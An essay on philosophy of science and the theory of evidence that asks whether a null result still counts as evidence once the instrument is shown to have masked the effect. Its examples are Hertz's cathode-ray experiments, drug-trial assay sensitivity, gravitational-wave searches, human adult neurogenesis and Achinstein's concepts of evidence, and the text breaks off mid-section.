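# Whether a null result remains evidence of absence once the instrument is found to have hidden the effect

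## What a null result claims, and how Hertz's was overturned

A test for an effect gives a null result when it does not detect one. A driver who sees the fuel gauge on empty has a null result for petrol. Scientists report null results because a good one supports a negative claim, for instance that a drug does nothing for a disease. Sometimes a later investigator finds that the instrument could not have detected the effect even if it had been present. It is then unclear whether the old result was ever evidence that the effect was absent, and whether it still is.

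In 1883 the physicist Heinrich Hertz ran two tests for electric charge in cathode rays and found no sign of any. Cathode rays are streams of electrons, which carry charge. In 1897 the physicist J. J. Thomson explained that one of the tests had come out negative because gas left in the tube had cancelled the electric field that should have pushed the rays aside.

### The basic terms

Evidence of absence is a result that supports the claim that an effect does not exist, which makes it stronger than a lack of evidence. A driver who has not looked at the fuel gauge has no evidence of petrol in the tank, but that gives her no reason to think the tank is empty.

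Whether a null result is evidence of absence depends heavily on the test's sensitivity, the probability that the test registers the effect when the effect is present. A smoke alarm that sounds in 95 of 100 kitchen fires has a sensitivity of 95 percent, so its silence is good evidence that nothing is burning. If it sounded in only five of 100 fires, its silence would be almost no evidence. Sensitivity also depends on the conditions of the test, so the same alarm may work well in a kitchen and badly in a draughty barn.

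A mask is a fault or confound that stops an instrument from registering an effect that is present. A total mask reduces sensitivity to zero, as when a fuel gauge is jammed on empty and would read empty even if the tank were full. A partial mask only lowers sensitivity. For example, a smoke alarm with dust in it may still detect thick smoke but miss thin smoke.

Finding a mask undercuts a null result, which means it removes the support that the result gave to a claim. Rebutting a claim means giving direct support to its opposite. If a mechanic tells a driver that her fuel gauge is jammed, he undercuts her reason for thinking the tank is empty, but she still has no reason to think there is petrol in it. If he lowers a stick into the tank and it comes out wet, he rebuts the claim that the tank is empty, and he could do so without knowing anything about the gauge.

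### Hertz's two tests

Cathode rays appear when a high voltage drives a current through a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. The rays travel from the negative terminal, the cathode, and make the glass at the far end glow green. By the early 1880s, physicists had two explanations for them. William Crookes in England had argued in 1879 that they were streams of charged particles. Eugen Goldstein and most other physicists in Germany believed they were a disturbance in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light.

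Everyone agreed that a magnet bent the rays. Electrostatic tests looked more decisive, because a charged particle exerts an electric force on its surroundings and an electric field exerts a force on it. In *Experiments on the Cathode Discharge*, Hertz (1883) asked separately whether the rays produce electric forces near them and whether outside electric forces affect their course.

Hertz wanted to answer these questions for the rays alone. Earlier in the same work he had hung a small magnet over a flat discharge vessel and traced the path of the current from the magnet's deflections. In some places, he reported, the current ran almost at right angles to the rays. He concluded that the rays accompanied the current but were not its path, and he called rays separated from the current "pure" cathode rays. To produce them, he surrounded the cathode almost completely with the anode, the positive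 terminal, and let the rays out through wire gauze. His large battery was no longer available, so he used a small induction coil, whose sudden, irregular pulses were poorly suited to electrostatic measurement. He admitted that this made the results less sharp, but he thought the main conclusion was safe.

For the first question he used an electrometer, an instrument whose needle turns when charge reaches it. He wrapped the far part of the tube in a metal mantle, connected the mantle to the electrometer, and put an earthed metal case around the whole to keep out stray electric forces. Any charge inside the mantle, even without touching it, would draw opposite charge out of the electrometer by induction and move the needle.

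He also checked that the arrangement worked. He replaced the tube with a metal rod, about the same size as the rays and in about the same position, and connected it to the cathode. The needle swung too far to measure, and he estimated the swing at 2,000 to 3,000 scale divisions. The rod was what is now called a positive control, a known signal used to show that the instrument would have registered the effect. With the rays in place of the rod, the needle trembled through only ten or twenty divisions, which Hertz attributed to irregularities in the discharge. He concluded that if the rays were streams of charged particles, the potential at their outer surface was at most a hundredth of the cathode's.

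Hertz reported a complication. When he started the coil after a long rest, the needle moved by 150 to 200 divisions, indicating negative charge on the tube. The deflection then stayed constant however often he switched the coil off and on, and it lasted for hours after the discharge had stopped. It changed at once, however, if he brought up a magnet while the discharge was running. He accepted that electricity was getting through the gauze but denied that it had anything to do with the rays, because the rays went on passing freely after the charge had stopped building up, and their return after a pause added no noticeable charge. So his electrometer did register negative charge in the tube, at between 5 and 10 percent of the rod's effect. His null result applied only to charge that came and went with the rays.

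The deflection test used a second tube, 26 cm long. A fine wire in the path of the rays cast a sharp shadow on the glowing patch at the end, and any bending of the rays would shift the shadow. A magnetic field half as strong as the horizontal part of the earth's moved it clearly. Hertz then placed the tube between two strongly charged plates, and the shadow did not move. He saw that the field might have rearranged the charges inside the tube so that they cancelled it. To rule this out, he put two metal strips inside the tube, 2 cm apart, so that the rays ran between them for 12 cm. He connected the strips to a battery of twenty Daniell cells, which gave one Daniell, or about 1.1 volts, per millimetre, and the shadow still did not move.

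He then tried 240 Planté cells, an early kind of storage battery. These could not force a discharge across the gap on their own, but as soon as the coil started and cathode rays filled the space, the battery discharged through the gas and an arc formed. Even twenty or thirty cells were enough. Hertz remarked that this agreed with Johann Hittorf's discovery that very small voltages can break through a space already filled with cathode rays. When he weakened the discharge by putting a large liquid resistance in the circuit, the glowing image was somewhat distorted near the negative strip, but the middle of the shadow had not visibly moved.

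Hertz backed the finding with a calculation. A magnetic field *B* pushes a particle of charge *e* and speed *v* with a force *evB*, and an electric field *F* pushes it with a force *eF*. A weak magnetic field bent the rays, but an electric field of one Daniell per millimetre (about 1,100 volts per metre) did not. If the rays were charged particles, the magnetic force therefore had to be larger than the electric force, which requires *v* to exceed *F/B*. With *B* at 10⁻⁵ tesla, roughly half the horizontal strength of the earth's field, *F/B* is 110,000 kilometres per second. This matches Hertz's own figure of eleven earth-quadrants (pole-to-equator distances) per second, a speed he thought scarcely probable. From both tests and his earlier magnetic work, he concluded that the electrostatic and electromagnetic properties of the rays were "either nil or very feeble".

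### Thomson and the conducting gas

Thomson repeated the deflection experiment and at first got the same null result. He did not take this as confirmation. Cathode rays make the gas they pass through conductive, and conductive gas between the plates would shield the rays from the electric force.

The rays break up some of the gas between the plates into positive and negative ions. The negative ions drift to the positive plate and collect there, while the positive ions collect at the negative plate. Each layer of ions offsets the charge of the plate it covers, which weakens the field in the space between. The ions keep drifting as long as any field remains, and if there are enough of them, the field in the middle falls almost to zero. The battery still holds the plates at their full difference of potential, but nearly all of that difference now lies across thin regions close to the plates.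 The force on a ray particle depends on the field where it is, so a particle halfway between the plates experiences almost none. In a later account excerpted in *Elements and Atoms*, Thomson compared the gas to the metal covering of an electroscope, which shuts out electric forces from outside.

This also invalidates Hertz's speed calculation. He had calculated *F* from the battery and the distance between the strips, but if the field at the rays was close to zero, so was the lowest speed consistent with his observations. Very fast particles were also possible. Smith (1997), in *J. J. Thomson and The Electron*, reports that Thomson later measured speeds of about 7 to 43 percent of the speed of light. The top of that range exceeds the 37 percent that Hertz had found hard to believe.

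Thomson could reduce the gas's masking effect in two ways, one of which was to put the plates where the gas conducted badly. *Cathode Rays*, his lecture at the Royal Institution on 30 April 1897, describes a tube with two conductors inside the dark space, the unlit region next to the cathode. When he connected one conductor to earth, the rays bent decidedly to one side, and when he connected the other, they bent the opposite way. He attributed this to the gas in the dark space conducting poorly or not at all.

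His other way was to remove the gas, which he reported in a paper published that October. He found that the conductivity between the plates dropped very rapidly as he pumped more gas out of the tube, which suggested that a deflection might show at a high enough vacuum. The rays drove more gas out of the glass walls, so, as Smith recounts, Thomson and his assistant had to run the tube and empty it again several times before the ions stopped interfering with the deflection.

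At high vacuum the rays bent away from the negative plate and towards the positive one, as negatively charged particles should, and the displacement grew in proportion to the voltage. With plates 1.5 cm apart, Thomson could detect the displacement at two volts. This is a field of about 0.13 volts per millimetre, roughly an eighth of what Hertz believed he had applied with his Daniell cells.

Thomson's observations on the way to high vacuum are evidence against the objection that the vacuum produced the deflection by changing something else about the rays. When the tube was just empty enough for the deflection to begin, the glowing patch moved as he connected the battery and then slowly returned to its starting place, as it should if a few ions need time to drift across and cover the plates. At higher voltages the gas occasionally broke down in a bright discharge, and the patch immediately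 jumped back. In both cases the patch returned because the state of the gas had changed, while the rays and the plates stayed the same.

Hertz had come close to Thomson's explanation. He suspected that a charge inside the tube was cancelling the field and moved his plates to deal with it, but the new position left them in the same gas. He also saw a battery discharge through the space between the strips whenever the rays filled it, but he treated this as a nuisance and used a resistance to control it. The distortion near the negative strip fits Thomson's explanation, since the field remains close to the plates after it has disappeared from the middle. Supporters of the ether theory instead attributed such deflections to the discharge between the electrodes. The test with the magnet showed that the shadow would move if the rays bent, but not whether the electric field reached them.

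In the terms set out earlier, Thomson's conductivity measurements undercut Hertz's null result, and the deflection he then obtained rebutted the conclusion Hertz had drawn from it. A physicist who had only the conductivity measurements would have had good reason to stop treating the null result as evidence about the rays, but no new reason to think the rays were charged.

### How the charge was caught

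The electrometer test has a separate history. In 1895 Jean Perrin in Paris placed two metal cylinders, one inside the other, in front of the cathode. He earthed the outer cylinder, connected the inner one to an electroscope, and made a small hole in each to let the rays through. The inner cylinder took on a negative charge when the rays entered it, but none when he bent them away with a magnet.

Ether theorists could accept Perrin's finding that the cathode threw off charged particles and still deny that these were the rays. As Thomson put their view in his lecture, the particles had no more to do with the rays than a bullet has to do with the flash of the rifle. So he set the cylinders to one side, where the rays would miss them unless a magnet bent the beam. With the magnet off, the electrometer registered only a small charge. This changed little as he increased the bending, until the glowing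 trace of the rays reached the slit and a large negative charge entered. When he bent the rays past the slit, the charge fell again. In some runs, enough charge entered in one second to raise a capacity of 1.5 microfarads by 20 volts, or about 30 millionths of a coulomb. If the charge had merely accompanied the rays, it would have had to follow them however the magnet bent them.

Perrin and Thomson rebutted Hertz's result by catching the charge in metal inside the tube, whereas he had looked for its influence from outside the glass. Their experiments revealed no fault in his electrometer, which had responded strongly to the rod. In Thomson's apparatus, the charge on the inner cylinder rose to a certain value and then stopped rising, although the rays kept coming, because the gas had become a conductor and charge leaked away as fast as it arrived. Hertz's negative reading similarly built up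 once and then held steady, so he may have registered the charge of the rays and explained it away. But the two arrangements differed a good deal, and the resemblance does not prove that the cause was the same.

Some philosophical retellings conflate the two tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, by Allan Franklin and Slobodan Perovic, describes the missing deflection and gives "nil or very feeble" as Hertz's conclusion from it, though he also drew that conclusion from the electrometer test. Smith contrasts Perrin's result with Hertz's mapping of the current and omits the electrometer. This hardly matters for a history of the electron, but it matters for the theory of evidence, because the gas is known to have hidden the effect only in the deflection test. A reader who applies the gas explanation to everything Hertz reported will credit Thomson with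 finding a fault in the electrometer test that he did not claim to have found.

Scholars also dispute whether the later experiments replicated Hertz's by Hertz's own standards. The historian Jed Buchwald has argued that they did not, and the philosopher James Mattingly has replied that they did. The deflection tests clearly overlap, since Thomson began by reproducing Hertz's null result. The electrometer test is harder to settle. Hertz accepted only rays he had separated from the current, and he counted them as pure once they had passed through the opening in the anode and the wire gauze beyond it. Thomson passed his rays through a slit in an earthed metal plug, and someone who shared Hertz's view of the discharge could question whether that made them pure enough. If Buchwald is right, Hertz's electrometer reading can still be a sound observation even though his conclusion about the rays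 was false.

### Three verdicts on the deflection result

Cathode rays are charged, so Hertz's conclusion that they were uncharged was wrong. His null result could still have been evidence for it, since good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion.

The missing deflection may never have been evidence that the rays were neutral. With so much gas in the tube, the shadow would have stayed still whether the rays were charged or not. On this view, the defect Thomson discovered in 1897 had already deprived the 1883 result of any value as evidence. The philosopher Peter Achinstein reaches this conclusion for evidence in the objective sense, and Deborah Mayo's requirement that a test be able to expose an error supports it. It follows that careful scientists can be mistaken about whether they have any evidence, even when nothing in their records reveals the mistake.

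Others will say that the result was evidence until 1897 but not afterwards. This fits how scientists usually say that a finding "no longer counts", and it allows that physicists who relied on Hertz for fourteen years had some evidence for their view. But nothing about the tube, the gas or the rays in Hertz's laboratory changed in 1897. If the result stopped being evidence that year, its status must have depended on what physicists believed, and anyone who holds this view has to explain why their beliefs should settle whether one fact supports another.

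The remaining verdict is that the result was, and still is, evidence of neutrality relative to what Hertz knew, but not relative to what Thomson knew. Both statements hold at all times, so this verdict doesn't need a date when the result stopped being evidence. Their meaning depends on how one describes Hertz's knowledge. He knew that the shadow he observed responded to a weak magnet and that he had moved his plates inside the glass. He also knew, from Hittorf and from his own arc, that the space between those plates conducted electricity whenever the rays were in it.

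## Establishing that the instrument hid the effect

Suppose a team sweeps a field with a metal detector, looking for an iron cannonball, and hears nothing. A year later someone points out that this model has a filter that ignores iron, so that treasure hunters don't have to dig up every nail. At this point the team only suspects that the filter masked a cannonball. They then bury a similar ball, switch the filter on, pass the detector over it and hear nothing, which shows that the filter could have hidden a cannonball. To learn whether it affected the original sweep, they have to find out whether the filter was on that day.

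People tend to describe all of these findings as "the filter hid the ball", but they justify different responses. Anyone can suspect that a null result was masked, so a suspicion is only a reason to check. Proof that the filter can silence the detector is a reason to stop relying on the sweep until someone has looked up the settings. If the filter was on, the sweep is no evidence that the field is empty. But the field may still be empty, so even then nobody has shown that the filter hid anything.

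### The order of the checks

The team should start by stating the mechanism precisely enough to predict what the instrument will miss and what it will still detect. For example, if the filter throws out signals typical of iron, the detector should miss a nail and find a silver coin, and both are easy to test. The team could predict very little from the vaguer claim that the detector is unreliable.

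Sometimes the design alone shows that an instrument would hide the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives an example from the search for weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction. One experiment was originally designed to record an event only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Neutral currents do not produce the high-energy muon that the trigger required, so the apparatus could have run for years without recording one. The experimenters changed the trigger only after others had stressed to them how important the search was to theory.

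The team then runs a positive control by burying a ball of the right size at a realistic depth in the same field and sweeping it with the original settings. The team buries the ball because a partial mask can stop a weak signal but let through the strong signal from a ball on the surface. If the detector sounds on six of 20 passes, the mask is partial and the team can estimate the detector's sensitivity at roughly 30 percent. The known signal also has to enter the instrument before the point where the mask acts. Tapping the headphones shows only that the headphones work. Hertz's magnet had the same weakness as a control because it bypassed the electric field.

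The team then switches the filter off, checks that the detector sounds over the buried ball, and switches the filter on again to see whether the detector goes silent. This last step matters because removing the filter often changes something else. Someone who opens the settings menu may also restart the machine, and the restart may be what fixed the detector. Thomson got a version of this check without arranging it, when leftover gas in his tube let the rays bend and then slip back.

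The team still needs evidence from the day of the original sweep, such as saved settings or a logbook, to show that the filter was on. Notes written before anyone suspected the fault are especially useful because their writer had no reason to favour either side.

Finally, the team has to check that turning off the filter has not created a false positive, because the detector now also responds to nails and iron-rich stones. A sound in the old field therefore proves little until the team has either dug there or swept a plot known to contain no cannonball.

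### Repeating the search

If the team repeats the sweep with the filter off and digs up a cannonball, they have both undercut the old result and rebutted its conclusion.

If the repeat is also null, the old sweep is still not evidence of absence, because it would have found nothing whatever lay in the ground. The new sweep is evidence of absence to the extent that its own positive control shows it would have found a ball. The team therefore has one good null result, not two. They should also check that they removed the mask, since Hertz did not remove it when he moved his plates.

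Sometimes nobody can repeat the search. Builders may have covered the field, a laboratory may have used up its tissue, or a company may have withdrawn the version of an AI model that an evaluator tested. The team can still test the filter on similar soil elsewhere and look for records of the settings used in the original sweep. If the filter blocks the detector's signal completely and the records show that it was on, the sweep no longer supports the claim that the field is empty, and the claim rests on any other evidence. If the records are missing, the sweep is still some evidence, and how much depends on how likely it is that the filter was on.

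### Failed and negative drug trials

A drug trial can miss a working drug for many reasons, and researchers have no single setting to look up, so some build a positive control into the trial itself. The relevant guideline is ICH E10, which an international body of regulators and drug companies agreed on in 2000. The American edition, the US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines assay sensitivity as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment".

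A trial demonstrates assay sensitivity when it finds that one treatment beats another, but not when it finds no difference. If a drug fails to beat placebo, either the drug was ineffective or the trial, as designed and run, could not have distinguished an effective drug from a placebo. Similarly, a trial in which a drug appears not to cause a side effect such as liver damage is informative only if the trial would have detected the damage, and the guideline recommends that such a trial ordinarily include a drug known to cause that harm.

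The guideline lists several ways in which a trial can lose assay sensitivity:

- Patients do not take the drug.
- They take other medicines that interfere with it or leave it little to improve.
- They tend to recover on their own.
- Some of them do not have the disease.

In depression, anxiety, dementia, angina, seasonal allergies and some other conditions, even well-run trials often fail to separate drugs that work from placebo.

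Researchers can find out which kind of null result they have by running a three-arm trial, with one group on the new drug, one on placebo and one on an established drug. The table shows two such trials with invented numbers. Each group has 100 patients, and each cell shows how many improved. Suppose earlier trials found that about 20 more patients in 100 improved on the established drug than on placebo.

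| Invented trial | Placebo | Established drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 55 | 36 |
| B | 35 | 38 | 36 |

Trial A is a negative trial. It detected the established drug's full benefit, so it would probably have detected a similar benefit from the new drug. It has not been shown to detect an advantage of five in 100, and could easily have missed a benefit that small. Trial B is a failed trial because the established drug did not beat placebo either.

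The new drug did equally well in both trials. Its advantage over placebo is 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −12 to +14. A researcher who saw only the results for the new drug and placebo would conclude from either trial that the new drug cannot have a 20-point benefit. But in trial B the interval for the established drug runs from about −10 to +16, which excludes its known 20-point benefit. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and whatever reduced the established drug's effect could have reduced the new drug's too. Enrolling more patients of the same kind would narrow both intervals without fixing this problem. The established drug could also be a bad comparison, for instance if many of the patients had already failed to respond to it before they enrolled.

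A large trial of St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression, had a result much like trial B's. Scientific American's *Study Finds St. John's Wort Ineffective against Depression* reports that researchers randomly assigned 340 patients to the herb, a placebo or the antidepressant sertraline, and followed them for at least eight weeks. *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder* (Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group, 2002) reports that 31.9 percent of patients on placebo responded fully, against 23.9 percent on the herb and 24.8 percent on sertraline. Neither treatment beat placebo on the main measure. Sertraline did beat it on a secondary one, a rating of overall improvement, so the trial had some sensitivity. The investigators allowed that low assay sensitivity might explain the result, but they also thought it noteworthy that the herb showed no favourable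 trend at all. Without the sertraline group, readers would have taken the trial as straightforward evidence that the herb does not work.

Most null results in this field would benefit from being examined in the same way. *Antidepressant Signal Detection in the Clinical Trials Vortex* (Dunlop and Rapaport, 2015) points out that in about half the trials of antidepressants that the FDA eventually approved, the drug did not beat placebo, although some of the trials used doses that later proved too low. It also discusses a trial of vortioxetine that found no benefit at 10 or 15 mg a day. That trial did not include an established drug for comparison, so nobody can say whether it was failed or negative. Of four earlier vortioxetine trials that did include one, two were positive, one was negative and one had failed.

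Dunlop and Rapaport doubt that the null trial failed for the usual reason given for failed antidepressant trials, that so many patients improve on placebo that the drug has little room to do better. Only 28.4 percent of its placebo group responded, compared with 45 percent in a successful trial outside the United States. They suspect that the American trials enrolled many patients who were unlikely to respond to any treatment, partly because of poverty and long unemployment. This could plausibly have hidden an effect of the drug, but it is still only a suspicion, and they propose that future trials measure deprivation to test it.

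### The experimenters' regress

An established drug can serve as a control because doctors already know that it works. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that scientists searching for something entirely new are in a worse position. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarizes Collins's point that a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. If nobody knows whether the effect exists, nobody can tell whether a detector that registers nothing is working properly or missing the effect. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. He thinks scientific communities escape it by negotiation, in which careers and other interests play a part. He denies that a substitute signal gives an independent reason to trust the detector.

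Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, and six other experiments found nothing. Collins argues that the physicists who rejected Weber's claim had no neutral way to decide whether his detector was producing false signals or the others were missing real ones.

Allan Franklin replies that they did have one. Weber's critics put acoustic pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them, whereas Weber's method of analysis failed to find such pulses. The critics also ran their own data through Weber's method, in case their analysis was hiding the waves, and still found none. They looked for pulses longer than theory predicted. Weber had admitted a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

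The calibration breaks the circle because a physicist can know how much energy is in a pulse without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. It validates only the part of the experiment that the pulse passes through. Physical theory has to address whether a gravitational wave would disturb the detector as an acoustic pulse does, and a determined critic can still raise that question. Franklin claims only that such checks give good reasons for belief, and he accepts that experimenters have applied them and still been wrong.

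This seems a sufficient answer for most masked results. The dispute is usually about an ordinary part of the instrument, such as a filter or a layer of gas, and one can test that part with a signal nobody disputes. Collins's objection has more force when critics of a null result say that the real effect differs from every available substitute in exactly the way that would make the instrument miss it. Even then, a calibrated null result can rule out an effect of a particular strength. Weber's critics were right that there were no gravitational waves of the strength he reported, though they would have been wrong to conclude that there were none, since physicists detected far weaker ones in 2015.

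### New neurons in the adult hippocampus

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether their methods hid new neurons in adult humans in this way. Rodents produce new neurons throughout life in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Most researchers believed that adult humans did too until Sorrells, Paredes and colleagues (2018) reported a null result in *Human hippocampal neurogenesis drops sharply in children to undetectable levels in adults*.

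"Human hippocampal neurogenesis drops sharply in children to undetectable levels in adults" (Sorrells et al., 2018) examined 59 samples of human hippocampus, 37 taken after death and 22 during epilepsy surgery. The study used antibodies that attach to two proteins, doublecortin (DCX) and PSA-NCAM, and counted a cell as a young neuron if it carried both and looked like one. In the layer where new neurons should settle, it found about 1,618 such cells per square millimetre at birth, 293 at one year, 12 at seven years and 2.4 at 13, with one brain at each age. It found none in autopsy tissue from 17 adults aged 18 to 77 or in tissue from 12 adults with epilepsy.

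Critics blamed the way laboratories preserve brains. *The Neurogenic Niche*, a 2026 review, describes the proposed mechanism. Formalin preserves tissue by linking its proteins with chemical bridges, and after long exposure the bridges become so dense that an antibody can no longer reach its target. The review cites studies that kept tissue in formalin for under 24 hours, or heated it strongly to free the proteins, and found plentiful DCX-carrying cells in old people, which standard preparation had not shown.

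The best-known of these studies came from María Llorens-Martín's laboratory in Madrid. In 2019 Elena Moreno-Jiménez and colleagues there reported thousands of immature neurons in the dentate gyrus of healthy adults. According to the 2026 review *Humanised Environmental Enrichment*, their healthy sample was 13 people aged 43 to 87, whose tissue they had processed under controlled conditions. The team also found that long fixation made DCX-carrying cells harder to see in human tissue.

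The same laboratory then tested the effects of long fixation and a long wait between death and preservation in mice (Gallardo-Caballero, Rodríguez-Moreno and colleagues, 2023, *Prolonged fixation and post-mortem delay impede the study of adult neurogenesis in mice*). Mice make a good positive control because nobody doubts that adult mice produce new neurons. If the stain fails to show them, the handling of the tissue must be at fault. So there is good evidence that this kind of handling could hide young neurons.

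Whether it hid them in 2018 depends on how Sorrells and colleagues treated their samples. They preserved the surgical tissue from epilepsy patients within an hour of removing it, so a delay before preservation cannot explain the null result in those patients. They preserved the autopsy samples up to 48 hours after death. After an initial fixation, they typically cut the brains into blocks about 1.5 cm thick and fixed them for two more days. That is longer than the 24 hours the critics recommend, but much shorter than the several weeks that *The Neurogenic Niche* describes as common for whole hemispheres. Fixation could therefore have hidden the effect in the original study only if masking begins within the first few days.

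Sorrells and colleagues also had positive controls. To check that their methods could detect young neurons, they used them on fetal and infant tissue and found plenty, as the group explained in American Scientist's *No Evidence For New Adult Neurons*. Critics have questioned this comparison. According to the 2019 review *Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis in Different Taxonomic Groups*, children often die in hospital, so their brains are preserved sooner after death, and their brains differ from adult ones in water content and in how much they glow under the microscope without any stain.

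The group's better control was to look for young neurons elsewhere in the adult brains. In two of them, they examined the wall of the ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, and found a few DCX-carrying cells shaped like migrating young neurons. They later reported young neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, in adult samples whose hippocampus had shown none, and argued that poor preservation could not explain the absence.

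This is strong evidence against total masking, since the same preservation left the protein detectable a short distance away, but weaker evidence against partial masking. Nobody knew how many young neurons the ventricle wall should contain, so finding a few gives no estimate of how many the stain missed. A critic could also object that young hippocampal neurons carry less of the protein and become undetectable first. Collins had this kind of objection in mind, but researchers could check this one by fixing pieces of the same hippocampus for different lengths of time.

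The Sorrells group has also argued that the Madrid result may be a false positive. *Positive Controls in Adults and Children Support That Very Few, If Any* (Sorrells, Paredes and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers who treat the tissue twice to free its proteins find that DCX antibodies stain many cells in the adult dentate gyrus. Those cells may not be new, however. In 2018 the group saw the antibodies stain some glia, the brain's supporting cells, and it regards many of the stained neurons in other laboratories' pictures as mature.

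Tissue from epilepsy surgery gives them some support. *Analysis of proliferating neuronal progenitors and immature neurons in the human hippocampus* (2019) found many cells carrying PSA-NCAM in control patients but very few dividing cells on their way to becoming neurons. It concluded that neurons of an immature type need not be recently formed, and that adults produce few new neurons. If so, better preservation could reveal real cells that had been hidden yet provide little evidence about whether adults make neurons. *Evidences for Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis in Humans* (Moreno-Jiménez, Terreros-Roncal and colleagues, 2021) argued the opposite, though it acknowledged that direct evidence in humans had remained elusive.

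Some evidence doesn't depend on DCX antibodies. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s raised the level of carbon-14 in the air, and the carbon-14 in a cell's DNA reflects the level when the cell formed. Kirsty Spalding and colleagues used this to date hippocampal neurons from people aged 19 to 92. *Humanised Environmental Enrichment* reports their estimate that the hippocampus gains about 700 neurons a day. Sorrells and colleagues replied that the results varied widely between people and that many individual samples were consistent with little or no renewal.

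In 2025 Ionut Dumitru, Jonas Frisén and colleagues in Stockholm looked for the dividing cells directly. They read the active genes in individual cell nuclei, used machine learning to pick out candidates, and reported dividing neural progenitors in the adult dentate gyrus. This bears on the most important gap in the case for adult neurogenesis, and it is evidence against the claim that adults make no new neurons even if fixation had nothing to do with the 2018 result. It does not show that adults make many new neurons, and Sorrells and colleagues had allowed for very rare neurogenesis from the start.

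Reviewers in 2026 still describe the field as divided. Loumpourdi (2026), in *Do new neurons grow in the adult human hippocampus?*, attributes the conflicting reports to differences in method, and *The Neurogenic Niche* emphasizes fixation. On the evidence so far, long fixation can hide young neurons, but nobody has established how many it hid in the 2018 samples. A direct test would divide fresh hippocampal tissue from the same adults, fix one half by the 2018 protocol and the other for less than a day, and have people count the young neurons without knowing which half they came from. Adding a marker of cell division would help show whether any extra cells were new.

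## Achinstein's test of whether the result was ever evidence

Suppose a driver's fuel gauge reads empty, and a mechanic later tells her that it had jammed there. On Peter Achinstein's theory, she never had the kind of evidence of an empty tank that scientists want, because the gauge had jammed before she looked at it. Most people would say that she had evidence and lost it when the mechanic told her.

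Achinstein began to separate different senses of "evidence" in a 1978 paper, "Concepts of Evidence". *The Book of Evidence* (Achinstein 2001) has a chapter called "Concepts of evidence, or how the electron got its charge". His best-known example is Hertz's deflection test, and he concludes that Hertz never had evidence, in the sense that matters to science, that cathode rays were uncharged.

### Four senses of the word

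In *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science*, Newman (2012) recounts Achinstein's example of Sam, a patient with spots on his belly. On Monday, Sam's doctor takes the spots as evidence of measles. On Friday, tests show that Sam instead has a rare virus that produces the same spots in 1 percent of cases. Whether the spots were evidence of measles depends on what the question means.

If the question is what the doctor believed, the spots were evidence on Monday but not by Friday. Achinstein calls this subjective evidence, and the belief behind it can be quite unreasonable. Huang (2019), in *A Tool-Based View of Theories of Evidence*, gives the example of courtroom spectators who think a man is guilty mainly because he has a previous assault conviction.

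We may instead be asking what the doctor had good grounds to believe. Anyone who knew only what she knew on Monday would have been justified in taking the spots as a sign of measles, so the spots are epistemic-situation evidence relative to that knowledge. Friday's test results do not change this. They put the doctor in a new epistemic situation, relative to which the spots are not evidence of measles.

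Potential evidence is an objectively good reason to believe something, regardless of what anyone knows or believes. Huang describes a bloodstain left at a murder scene before anyone had invented DNA profiling. The stain was a good reason to believe that a particular man was the killer, but no detective at the time could have been justified in naming him on that basis. Sam's spots are potential evidence of measles because spots like his usually come from measles.

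Potential evidence for a hypothesis is veridical if the hypothesis is true and has an explanatory connection to the evidence. Sam's spots are not veridical evidence of measles, since he does not have measles. Achinstein thinks scientists care about this sense of evidence, just as the doctor wants to know what is wrong with Sam and not only what is usually wrong with patients who look like him.

### The formal conditions

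Let *H* be the hypothesis, *E* the result and *B* the background information, and let P(X | Y) stand for the probability of X given Y. In Huang's statement of the theory, *E* is potential evidence for *H*, given *B*, if it meets three conditions:

1. Given *E* and *B*, it is more probable than not that an explanatory connection links *H* with *E*.
2. The result and the background information are both true.
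3. *E* does not entail *H*.

For veridical evidence, *H* must also be true and the explanatory connection must actually exist.

*H* and *E* have an explanatory connection if *H* correctly explains *E*, *E* correctly explains *H*, or something else correctly explains both. For example, the fact that smoking causes lung cancer explains why the two are correlated. A man's lack of a heartbeat explains his death. If a coin has landed heads 100 times in a row, a heavy bias could explain both those tosses and a head on the next one. In Hertz's case, the connection would be that the shadow stayed still because the rays had no charge.

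The third condition excludes results that already contain the hypothesis. For example, Achinstein calls the fact that someone is a female student "too good to be evidence" that she is a student.

The threshold of one half rules out results that make a hypothesis only slightly more probable. Douven (2011), in *Peter Achinstein*, illustrates this with a lottery in which John has one ticket and Mary has the other 99. Many philosophers count anything that raises the probability of a hypothesis as evidence for it, so they would have to say that John's ticket is evidence that he will win. Achinstein objects that someone who knew how the tickets were divided would have no good reason to believe that John will win. The threshold also prevents a result from being evidence for both a hypothesis and its denial.

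The first condition implies that *H* itself is more probable than not. A correct explanation can only connect things that are true, so the rays' lack of charge cannot be the reason the shadow stayed still if the rays were in fact charged. Whenever the connection exists, *H* is true, which means that *H* is at least as probable as the connection. The relation between the two probabilities is:

P(connection | *E* and *B*) = P(connection | *H*, *E* and *B*) × P(*H* | *E* and *B*)

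The first factor on the right cannot be larger than 1, so if the left side is above one half, P(*H* | *E* and *B*) must be too. Suppose that, given the result, the rays have an 80 percent probability of being uncharged, and that if they are uncharged, there is a 90 percent probability that this explains the result. The probability of an explanatory connection is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent.

However, a hypothesis can be very probable without meeting the first condition. Douven mentions Jim, a man who takes contraceptive pills. Given that he takes them, he will almost certainly not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. The first factor is close to zero, so Jim's taking the pills is not evidence that he will not become pregnant.

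### Hertz's null result in each sense

For Hertz's deflection test, *H* is the claim that cathode rays are uncharged. *E*, which Thomson never disputed, is the fact that the shadow did not move when Hertz charged the plates.

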